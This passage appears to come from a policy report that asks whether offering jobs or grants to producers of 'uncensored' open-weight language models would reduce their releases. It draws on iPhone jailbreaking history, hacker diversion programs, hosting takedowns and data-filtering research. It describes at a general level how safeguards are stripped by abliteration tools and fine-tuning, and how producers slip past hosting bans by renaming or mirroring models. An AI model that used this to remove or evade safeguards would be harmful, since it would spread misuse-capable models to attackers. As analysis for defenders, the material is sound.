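Many people can't take these jobs because of where they live. Anthropic's job advertisement *Cross-functional Prompt Engineer* gives San Francisco as the location, so a producer in another country might have to move and get a visa. Teenagers who are still at school can't work full time. Employers also normally need a legal name to pay someone, which is a problem for producers who want to stay anonymous.

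A producer without a degree may have no better evidence of skill than the models they have published, but an employer may distrust them because of that work. A company that gives staff access to unreleased weights has good reason to be careful.

Grants can reach some of these people, since recipients can work part time from home. But a grant usually doesn't prevent other work, and it can increase uncensoring if it pays for computing, as the Andreessen Horowitz grant to Hartford did. A funder that wanted less uncensoring would have to pay for something else, such as testing defenses, and release the money in stages as the recipient delivered results.

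### iPhone jailbreaking

The closest historical case is iPhone jailbreaking, the practice of exploiting flaws in Apple's software so the phone's owner can install programs Apple hasn't approved. Despite the name, it is more like uncensoring a model than jailbreaking a chatbot, because people alter software on a device they own and share the tools and methods for doing so.

Motherboard's *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking* describes a community much like the producers'. In 2007 one volunteer published a 74-step guide to jailbreaking, and soon afterwards the website JailbreakMe could jailbreak an iPhone automatically when its user visited the site. The volunteers relied on donations and outside jobs. By 2011, Cydia, an alternative app store for jailbroken phones, had 4.5 million weekly users. A former Apple employee recalled that many of the hackers were young people with a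 lot of free time who did it for fun, the challenge and the camaraderie.

In August 2011 Apple hired Nicholas Allegra as an intern. Allegra, a 19-year-old known as Comex, had developed later versions of JailbreakMe. He said jailbreaking had been fun but that he had been "getting bored," according to MacRumors' *Comex, the Hacker Behind JailbreakMe.com, Hired as Apple Intern* (2011). VentureBeat reported that he had been looking for an internship since leaving Brown University the year before. He might therefore have cut back on jailbreaking even without the internship at Apple.

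Public jailbreaks continued after Allegra's internship began. Sophos' *Remember the last big jailbreak news?* (2021) describes a new one in February 2021, almost ten years later. Hiring one person didn't end the jailbreaks, though the community might have produced more of them without that hire.

A salary from Apple didn't always keep people out of the community either. Ben Byer, a core member of the best-known early jailbreaking group, had apparently worked for Apple as a security engineer since 2006. His teammates didn't know this at the time. Nobody has established whether Apple knew about his jailbreaking, but the case shows how easily someone with a pseudonym can work for a company and jailbreak its products.

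### Why the community declined

By 2017 public jailbreaks had become rare, and many of the leading hackers worked for Apple or private security companies. Hiring may have been one of several causes of the decline.

Apple's security improved a great deal. The company's head of security said in 2016 that a jailbreak required five to ten separate flaws. Demand also fell because Apple copied the most popular features. Jay Freeman, who created Cydia, described a "death spiral" in which fewer users attracted fewer developers, which gave people even less reason to jailbreak. Some of the original hackers also graduated and needed to earn a living.

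Prices rose as flaws became scarcer. Luca Todesco, a 19-year-old Italian, could jailbreak a new iPhone 7 in late 2016 but kept the method to himself. Motherboard estimated that the method might be worth up to $1 million to companies that trade in unknown flaws, while Apple's bounty program paid thousands. Todesco later said he would stop releasing jailbreaks and blamed the community's behavior.

Private sales of iPhone flaws reduce public jailbreak releases but don't necessarily reduce harm. Buyers pay for secret flaws because Apple hasn't fixed them, and some buyers want to spy on people. Attacks on iPhone users could therefore increase even as public jailbreaks become rarer.

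Later events help to separate these causes. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the code that starts older iPhones. Apple couldn't fix it because the code is permanently built into the hardware, and Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) predicted that the community would soon use the flaw to build a full jailbreak. Similarly, after Kaspersky exposed a spying campaign against iPhones, the release of a security bypass made a jailbreak for iOS 16 possible, according to iDownloadBlog's *Why iPhone jailbreaks aren’t released as frequently as they once were*. The article gives both Apple's security improvements and its hiring from the community as reasons for the decline.

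People were evidently still willing to build and publish jailbreaks when they had a suitable flaw, but flaws had become harder to find and more valuable to sell. Hiring may have contributed to the shortage by removing some of the people best at finding them, but I think stronger security mattered more because it made every remaining hacker less productive.

Stronger security can't protect open-weight models that have already been released, which resemble the old iPhones with the permanent flaw. Nobody seems to be offering producers of modified models anything like $1 million to keep a method secret, either. Of the causes that weakened iPhone jailbreaking, the loss of demand is probably the easiest to reproduce, since developers can make their models refuse fewer harmless requests.

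### Programs for young offenders

Police forces have tried to divert young hackers into legal work, though in youth justice research "diversion" usually means keeping someone out of court. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Formal Pre-Court Diversion Technical Report* (2025) combines 35 studies of pre-court programs for all kinds of crime and finds 14 percent less offending, with substantial variation between results. This suggests a modest benefit is possible, but probably few of the young people studied were hackers.

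The UK's Cyber Choices program, which the National Crime Agency coordinates, explains the law to people at risk of cybercrime and points them towards legal uses of their skills. The agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) uses police records up to September 2025 to follow 1,041 people whom police referred between December 2017 and April 2025.

| Outcome | People referred | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Proven computer misuse offense | 0.58% | 1.14% |
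| Any proven offense, under 18 | 15.1% | 32.9% |
| Any proven offense, adults | 8.5% | 25.8% |

The agency had no matched comparison group and says it can't draw causal conclusions from these figures. The national benchmarks for all crime cover people who have already received a caution or conviction. Police can refer someone to Cyber Choices for showing signs of getting involved in cybercrime, so many participants may already have been less likely to offend.

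The benchmark for computer misuse is even less suitable. It comes from a survey in which teenagers reported their own behavior, while the program's figure counts only offenses that police could prove. This difference could easily make the program look better than it is, although the agency calls its comparison conservative. If police proved one in ten offenses, the true rate among participants would be 5.8 percent, about five times the benchmark. The result also depends on only six people, and its margin of error (0.3 to 1.3 percent) includes the benchmark.

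*An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023) compared the agency's full-day workshops with police visits and warning letters. The workshops focused more on careers and legal ways to develop skills. The researchers invited 182 people to take an anonymous survey and got usable answers from 23, of whom 12 had attended a workshop.

Respondents rated how often they had done each of 14 activities, such as knocking websites offline or cheating in games, from 0 for never to 4 for daily. The average total fell from 10.8 to 0.5 among people who had attended a workshop and from 2.6 to 0.6 among the others. The two groups did not differ significantly afterwards. The survey had so few respondents that it could have missed a real advantage for the workshops, and some respondents had stopped before the police contacted them.

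Many producers would recognize these respondents' motives. Thirteen said they did it for fun, 12 for the challenge, and only two for money. After the workshops, one person started an apprenticeship and another a full-time job. These outcomes are encouraging, but nobody knows whether the two would have found work anyway. Bada and colleagues recommend a randomized trial.

Hack_Right, a Dutch program for young people who have committed a first cybercrime, comes closer to offering a job. *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers* describes how it places participants in organizations where they learn ethical hacking, complete technical assignments and reflect on their offense. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Hack_Right* reports an evaluation of 14 pilots based on 28 interviews. The people running the pilots were generally satisfied, but the participants were more critical. The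 evaluators studied the program's design and delivery, so they can't say whether it reduced reoffending.

Both countries' programs can also apply legal pressure, which AI companies cannot. Police can mention prosecution, and Hack_Right can replace part of a criminal case, but a producer who has broken no law can ignore the invitation.

### Police advertisements

The best-known evidence that police messages can reduce cybercrime comes from a National Crime Agency advertising campaign. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought Google advertisements that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters, services that knock websites offline for a fee. The advertisements warned that such attacks were illegal and linked to a page on the consequences and on legal alternatives in cybersecurity.

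Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), measured attacks with a network of decoy servers that attackers tried to use. They treated the United States as a comparison because Americans and Britons use many of the same online communities, but only people in the UK saw the advertisements. After scaling attacks on both countries to start at 100 in June 2016, they compared the trends:

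| Country | Slope, January to December 2017 | Slope during the advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.2 | –0.1 |
| United States | 5.3 | 6.8 |

Attacks on the UK stopped growing while attacks on the United States grew faster. Attacks on France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Russia also kept rising until April 2018, which makes it less likely that the United States was unusual. Attacks on the UK began growing again after a spike in August.

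This is a fairly strong result for a study without random assignment, but other events could have contributed. A British court sentenced a teenager over a major booter in the same month that the advertisements began, and attacks on the UK fell by 20 percent for three weeks. That drop was too short to explain six months of flat attack numbers by itself. The researchers also grouped attacks by the victim's country, which only roughly indicates where the attacker lives.

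Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) had less encouraging results in a larger follow-up, *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*. They examined seven campaigns in six European countries and compared those countries with six similar ones that had no campaigns. Using over two million recorded attacks, they found mixed effects and concluded that the campaigns were not clearly effective in the short term. The British result may have depended on the timing or the particular advertisements, or it may have been partly luck.

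The method would also be hard to apply to uncensoring. The advertisements reached customers who may not have known they were about to commit a crime, whereas publishing an uncensored text model appears to be lawful in the United States. An advertisement could still offer legal work, but neither study separates the effect of the offer from the effect of the warning.

### AI jailbreakers who found paid work

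AI companies have hired or funded some well-known jailbreakers. Alex Albert created Jailbreak Chat, a public collection of prompts for bypassing chatbots' safeguards, while he was a student, according to AI Engineer's *Alex Albert*. In June 2023 he announced in *Anthropic's first prompt engineer* that he had joined Anthropic. He had recently graduated and changed career plans.

Albert's newsletter had regularly covered jailbreaks. The last numbered report in its list of posts is dated May 11, 2023, seven weeks before the announcement. The list also includes a 2024 post about companies that build products on language models. The timing fits with Albert giving up a hobby for a related job, but graduating and moving could also explain why the reports stopped. Other people had already copied and contributed to the prompts, so his departure didn't remove them.

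Pliny, the pseudonymous jailbreaker who received an Andreessen Horowitz grant, reported doing contract work that included some red teaming in VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025) says that Pliny turned down a challenge from Anthropic and now helps lead a group of 28 hackers committed to "radical transparency." The podcast's producers altered Pliny's voice to keep Pliny anonymous. Contract work evidently suited someone who wanted to stay anonymous and keep publishing, while a job at Anthropic might have required giving up both.

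Hartford also kept publishing after his grant, but the grant was meant to support that work, so his case is weak evidence of how people respond to offers to do something else. Albert is the only one of the three who took a full-time job with a model developer, and the only one whose public work on jailbreaks appears to have tapered off. This is consistent with exclusivity making a difference, but people who accept such jobs may already have been more willing to stop.

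Testing companies could employ people who don't want to work for an AI developer. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular to test whether people could use their models for cyberattacks or fraud. Such a company can offer interesting work on several developers' models, though someone who objects to those developers' restrictions may see little difference between working for it and working for a developer.

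### Whether hiring rewards notoriety

Hiring well-known producers could encourage other people to become producers. When Apple hired Allegra, for example, the JailbreakMe site still carried his request for a job or internship, according to FutureFive's *JailbreakMe developer lands Apple internship* (2011). A tool that broke Apple's security had in effect served as his job application. Pereira (2011), in *iDevice hacker Comex to intern with Apple*, notes that Facebook had reportedly just hired George Hotz, another famous iPhone hacker.

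Even rare job offers could motivate people to uncensor small models, because doing so takes so little effort. If one producer in 1,000 gets a job worth $100,000 more to them than their next best option, the expected gain is $100 per producer, four times the $25 of effort in the earlier example. Ambitious people would have the strongest reason to respond and would probably choose conspicuous projects, such as being the first to uncensor a very capable model.

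These releases harm other people. The security researcher Mikko Hyppönen, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Apple JailBreakMe Vulnerability*, said that JailbreakMe's exploit had been very difficult to create but would be quite easy for someone else to modify. Two former Apple employees told Motherboard that attackers later modified one version of it.

There is no good estimate of how many people such hires attract. Reputation ranked low in the surveys of open-source developers and bug hunters, but one of Inie and colleagues' jailbreakers hoped to be hired. The 22 most prolific producers have made an average of 49 models each so far, while the average across all producers is 3.3. If hiring one of the 22 prevented another 49 models, 15 newcomers making 3.3 each would cancel out the benefit.

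Employers can avoid much of this problem by changing what they reward. They could recruit from open competitions such as Gray Swan's, where people attack models without releasing anything harmful. They could also hire people who have found a weakness and helped fix it, or built a safeguard that is harder to remove. An employer could announce that it will ignore any uncensored model published after a certain date when judging skill, so that releasing a new one no longer helps an applicant.

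Hiring through a competition may not divert anyone from uncensoring, because the best competitors may be people who would never have uncensored a model. A company that recruits only for talent can accept that, but one that wants to reduce uncensoring has to attract people who already produce uncensored models without giving others a reason to start. A reasonable compromise would be to invite known producers to compete without giving them an advantage.

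### Testing job offers with a lottery

A lottery could show whether paid work reduces public releases. A funder would advertise part-time remote work testing safeguards, open only to people who had published at least two uncensored models before the announcement, so that no one could qualify by publishing new ones. Applicants would privately prove that they controlled their accounts and take a skills test, and the funder would choose at random among those who passed.

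The researchers should compare everyone who received an offer with everyone who didn't, including people who turned the offer down. Comparing only those who accepted would repeat the problem with Albert's case, since people who want to stop are more likely to accept. The main outcome could be whether someone published another original uncensored model in the next year. Counting models would be less reliable because a few people make so many. The researchers should pair the most prolific applicants before the draw, so that one person in each pair gets an offer.

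Suppose 200 people qualify and 100 receive offers. If 40 percent of those with an offer published again, compared with 60 percent of those without one, the trial would have about an 82 percent chance of detecting the difference. To detect a drop from 60 to 50 percent just as reliably, it would need nearly 770 people, almost three quarters of the producers 10a Labs found. At ten hours a week and $50 an hour, each place would cost $26,000 a year, so pay for the smaller trial's 100 places would total $2.6 million.

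Some participants might secretly publish from new accounts. An anonymous survey of both groups, like the one Bada and colleagues used, could help estimate how often this happens, but it would need a much higher response rate. Unsuccessful applicants might also publish more than usual, either out of annoyance or to impress another employer. That would make the offers look more effective than they were, so the researchers should compare each group with its own record from the year before.

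The lottery wouldn't measure how many newcomers the program attracted, because news of the program would reach people outside the trial. The funder could advertise first in a few randomly chosen language communities and see whether more new producers appeared there than elsewhere. With so few communities, this comparison could detect only a large increase.

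## Whether fewer contributors would mean fewer uncensored models

If job offers led half of all producers to stop publishing, new uncensored models would appear less often, but the people who want them might barely notice. One good uncensored copy of a particular model is enough for everyone who wants one.

### Best-shot goods

Economists would call a free uncensored model a public good, because anyone can have it and one person's use leaves just as much for others. In the early 1980s, the economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted public goods by how people's contributions combine. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond gives cutting greenhouse gas emissions as an example of a summation good, because every country's efforts add up. Its example of a best-shot good is protection from an asteroid, because one successful mission saves everyone and failed ones add nothing. Hirshleifer also described weakest-link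 goods, which depend on the smallest contribution, as a dike's protection depends on its lowest point.

For people who want an uncensored copy of GLM-5.3, the supply is close to a best-shot good. People who want its safeguards to hold have a weakest-link problem, since one producer can undo the restraint of all the others. Sandler (2006) applies Hirshleifer's categories to defense, including the spread of weapons, and shows that the right policy can depend heavily on the category. Halving the total effort would halve a summation good, but it may not reduce a best-shot good if the best contributor is still working.

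Best-shot goods also encourage people to leave the work to somebody else. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had participants contribute in sequence and found, as the theory predicted, that free riding was greatest for best-shot goods. If producers behave the same way, some capable people publish nothing because a well-known account already covers the models they care about. Hiring the owner of that account could lead them to start publishing.

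Producers often upload another uncensored version of a model that already has several, so the free-riding model doesn't fit many of them. Variety also has some value, because a novelist and a security tester may want different models. A large drop in contributors would probably leave fewer niche models, even if every popular model still had an uncensored version.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study a similar problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, where any member of a group can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member means well and acts if they estimate that the action would benefit society, but the estimates contain random errors. When the action is harmful, the person who most overestimates its value decides for the whole group.

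If the true harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, each person has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly going ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent. One of the paper's historical examples is the hydrogen bomb. Four governments are thought to have known how it worked by the late 1970s, and all kept it secret. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm.

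Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could discuss the decision, defer to the group, or correct for the likelihood that they are the most optimistic member. In one version of the model with four people, each should act only if their estimate of the benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the errors in such estimates. A producer could apply this by asking why nobody else has uncensored a powerful new model. But if only a few days have passed, the reason may just be that the computing is expensive.

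Voluntary restraint has worked among scientists. American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause some genetic engineering research, and the pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines. Producers of uncensored models are much harder to organize, because many use pseudonyms and newcomers can join without anyone's approval. A vote among them would also be biased. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who think an action is harmful may never acquire the ability to do it, so they wouldn't be counted among those able to act.

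The strongest objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that much historical progress came from people who defied their peers. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. The reply essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than harmful ones. Weidmann, who saw unrestricted models as a check on concentrated power, would presumably have sided with Ellsberg. Whatever the value of these releases, they are hard to prevent when many people can each decide to make one.

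### The chance of at least one release

Let p be the chance that a given producer publishes a usable uncensored copy of a particular new model within a month. The chance that this producer doesn't is 1 − p. If n producers decide independently, the chance that none of them publishes is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Bostrom and colleagues use this formula for well-meaning agents, but it works for any motive. The table applies it to the 1,055 producers 10a Labs found, to half that number, to a tenth of it, and to a small group of specialists. The values of p are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

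| Producers | Chance for each | Chance of at least one release in a month | Expected wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,055 | 1% | 99.998% | 3 days |
| 528 | 1% | 99.5% | 6 days |
| 106 | 1% | 65.5% | 28 days |
| 10 specialists | 10% | 65% | 28 days |
| 5 specialists | 10% | 41% | 57 days |

Losing half of the 1,055 producers lowers the chance of a release by half a percentage point. The chance would fall to 50 percent only if all but 69 of them stopped. Losing half of the ten specialists, however, lowers the chance by 24 percentage points.

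The last column assumes that producers are identical and work at a steady rate. The expected wait for a group's first release is then inversely proportional to the number of producers, so halving the group doubles the wait. An increase from three days to six hardly matters, but an increase from 28 days to 57 gives defenders another month to fix the flaws that a dangerous model can find.

The rate of production gives a rough check on p. After Heretic's release, producers made about 338 originals a month, or about one per producer every three months. Those were spread over many different models, so an average p of 1 percent for any one model isn't absurd. But p must be much higher for a popular small model, and close to zero for most hobbyists when the model needs thousands of dollars of computing.

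### Shared tools and unequal skill

Producers' decisions aren't really independent, because they use the same tools and can copy a method once one person has worked out how to handle a new kind of model. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the common tool works on a new model within the month. If it does, each producer has a 2 percent chance of releasing a copy, and if it doesn't, nobody can. Each producer's average chance is still 1 percent, but the chance of at least one release falls from nearly 100 percent to about 50 percent.

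Dependence on a shared tool therefore makes a release less certain, but it doesn't make the number of producers matter more. Halving that number in this example leaves the chance at 50 percent, because 528 people are more than enough whenever the tool works. The tool's maintainers have far more influence over the result, so Heretic's progress after Weidmann's death is more informative than any count of accounts.

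The effect of losing contributors also depends on their skill. Suppose ten specialists each have a 10 percent chance of uncensoring a very large model, and 1,045 hobbyists each have a 0.1 percent chance. The chance that at least one of them releases an uncensored version is 88 percent. If five specialists leave, that chance falls to 79 percent. About 527 hobbyists would have to leave to lower it by the same amount.

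A program to divert labor should therefore look for the few people who can handle the most capable models. But these specialists are also the most likely to have good jobs already, and there is little evidence that hiring people makes them stop. The effect of their departure also wouldn't last if their methods ended up in an automated tool. The tool would raise hobbyists' chances of producing a release, and if 1,045 people each had even a 1 percent chance, at least one release would be practically certain.

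The number of contributors matters a little more when quality is considered, since a bad copy refuses too often or produces nonsense. If the quality of each attempt were random, the best of 1,000 copies would on average beat 99.9 percent of all possible attempts, and the best of 500 would beat 99.8 percent, so halving a large group would again change almost nothing. Halving a small group from ten to five would lower the figure from 91 to 83 percent. Quality also depends on skill, so losing the best producers would lower it more than losing a random selection. Users also can't always tell which copy is best.

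### How quickly the first copy appears

The time between a model's release and its first good uncensored copy would measure the labor supply better than the number of models published. For example, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 25, 2026, as Blanco reports, three days before its own deadline. The startup Abliteration launched its uncensored version six days later, on August 31, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). Those six days include any time the company needed to set up a paid service.

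Six days is an upper limit on the delay, because someone else may have finished earlier. If waits vary randomly as the formula assumes, a single wait of six days is consistent with an average anywhere from under two days to nearly eight months. GLM-5.3 also attracted unusual attention, so a less famous model would probably take longer.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If uncensoring takes six days, it adds almost nothing to the time this gap gives defenders, but a two-month delay would add considerably to it.

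Researchers could measure these delays fairly easily. 10a Labs used the publication date of every repository it counted, so they could match its data with the release dates of major models up to March 2026. They would also need to test the earliest copies, because a quick but useless upload shouldn't count. They could then compare the delays before and after Heretic's arrival. The running total of producers rose from about 640 to 1,055, which by itself should cut the expected wait by about 39 percent. A much larger cut would suggest that the tool mattered more than the extra people.

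### Repackagers as a bottleneck

10a Labs argues that supply is most concentrated at a later stage, among the repackagers. Three accounts made about half of the repackaged copies, so losing them would affect more copies than losing three average producers.

An account with a large market share may still be easy to replace. A few repackagers may dominate because their automated systems already meet demand, which leaves others no reason to compete. Other groups could take over some of the work. 10a Labs lists a three-person automated conversion service and a community of about 4,000 members that converts models for Apple computers. Conversion also takes less skill than uncensoring, so if the largest accounts closed, new ones would probably fill much of the gap.

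The removal of Triangle104, the second-largest repackager, from Hugging Face is a partial test. The account had 936 copies, and uncensored models made up 74 percent of everything it published. 10a Labs doesn't say whether the site or the owner removed the account. It says the models are still available in other people's copies, but doesn't say how many of them are.

10a Labs's suggestion that copies persist is also hard to reconcile with the bottleneck argument. If 936 copies can vanish without making the models harder to get, repackagers aren't much of a bottleneck. If the loss did make some models harder to get, copies are less persistent than 10a Labs suggests. Someone could settle this by checking how many of the 936 models still have another compressed version, and how long the missing ones took to reappear.

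Data on applications better support the idea that distribution matters. 10a Labs found that developers were starting about 30 GitHub projects a month using uncensored models in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, around the time Ollama's model library matured and several months before Heretic's release. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43 percent of the projects, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14 percent.

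Hartford's Dolphin models power 499 of the 1,643 applications, or 30 percent. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's library, where a developer can install it with one command. With one producer supplying so many of the known projects, this is very close to a best-shot good in practice. Dolphin's share also suggests that developers weren't waiting for more people to uncensor models. The count covers only public GitHub projects, though, and the match in timing doesn't prove that Ollama caused the growth.

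### What takedowns change

Hosting sites could try to remove uncensored models directly. Stokel-Walker (2026), writing for the AI news site Transformer, describes one such attempt in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for attacks on computer systems. In November, the same producer still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, which users could download after accepting some conditions. The producer claimed that this model refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

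Similar models from other producers also stayed up. The makers of one GLM-5.3 version said they had tested it on writing working ransomware. In July, Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Its policy bans models designed to gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, and the company didn't explain why it removed one model and left the others up.

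The label may have made the difference. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for attacks, so a rule against models built for that purpose leaves a general-purpose uncensored model in place, even if it can do everything the banned one could. A producer can often comply by choosing a more neutral name. The rule still has some value because a beginner searching for an attack tool may not find one, but it doesn't stop someone who knows what an abliterated model is.

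People also save models when they expect a ban. After Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would remove models of real people, its users organized to download them and upload them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face. *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted over 34,000 such models on Civitai, so the copied models may be only about 15 percent of the total. However, the two counts cover different dates, and other copies may be on other sites. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before the removal, which made copying the models easier.

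A takedown can therefore make models less convenient to get even if it doesn't eliminate them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that Hugging Face is "a natural magnet for the bad guys." Determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but mass availability also serves people who wouldn't do that. As *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out, Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets. A ban would send users to places that are harder to find and more likely to give them a virus.

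Suppose 900 casual users and 100 determined ones are thinking of misusing a model, and a takedown deters 80 percent of the casual group but only 5 percent of the determined one. The number of would-be misusers falls from 1,000 to 275, but 95 of the 100 people most likely to do serious harm still have the model. The takedown also inconveniences novelists and security testers, who have less reason than a criminal to search obscure websites for a copy.

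Takedowns probably work best on the largest models. Thousands of people can keep an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop, but few will store and share files many times that size for free. If a site removed a large model within hours of the first upload, before many people had copied it, users might have to wait for someone else to host it. The site would have to remove every new upload just as quickly, and a company that sells access to its own altered copy wouldn't be affected.

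### Training that resists tampering

A shortage of skilled contributors would matter more if developers made dangerous abilities harder to restore. Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so someone making an uncensored model only has to stop it from refusing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried removing dangerous knowledge from the training data.

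The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A simple filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. In one version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. In another, they used a small AI classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, and they saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

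O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The models still did poorly on questions about biological threats. Fine-tuning can typically undo safeguards added after the main training within several hundred steps, so filtering improved resistance by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly weakened one of the best existing defenses but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

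Each run of the attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors and cost roughly $70 at $2 per processor-hour, though processors this advanced can cost more. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be obtaining the documents. Their attack used a ready-made set of 24,453 from a research project that spent over $200,000 on its data and tests. They estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble a comparable set.

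This would change who can do the work. A typical producer knows something about language models but may know nothing about biology, and a tool like Heretic can't supply facts that a model never learned. If only 20 people had the right combination of skills and money, and each had a 0.5 percent chance of releasing a restored model in a given month, the chance of at least one release would be 9.5 percent. Because so few people could do the work, hiring half of them would nearly halve that chance, to 4.9 percent. But a restored model and the collection of documents would still be best-shot goods, since if one person published either, everyone else could use it.

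The experiment has important limits. O'Brien and colleagues used small models that were weaker than others of their size, and didn't train them to act as chatbots. They tested knowledge with questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous information, but didn't test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original multiple-choice test, so they used harder subsets to reduce this problem. A different attack might still recover more knowledge than theirs did.

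Filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A second defense, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped prevent this. No combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the relevant text. They point out that an attacker with a search tool that good could read the results directly, so the model may add little in those cases.

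Filtering also doesn't preserve refusals. A producer could still abliterate a filtered model and publish it, adding to the count of uncensored models. That model would agree to answer a question about a biological weapon, but its answer would be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to write toxic text. Cyberattacks are a difficult case for the same reason. GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits probably depends on broad programming skill, which a developer can't filter out without ruining the model for ordinary programmers.

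Young's tests showed no steady progress on refusals themselves from one release to the next. Producers can also choose which model to alter. If one developer's model becomes very hard to alter while a similarly capable one stays easy, people who want an uncensored model will use the easy one, so the extra protection will have little effect until other developers adopt it too.
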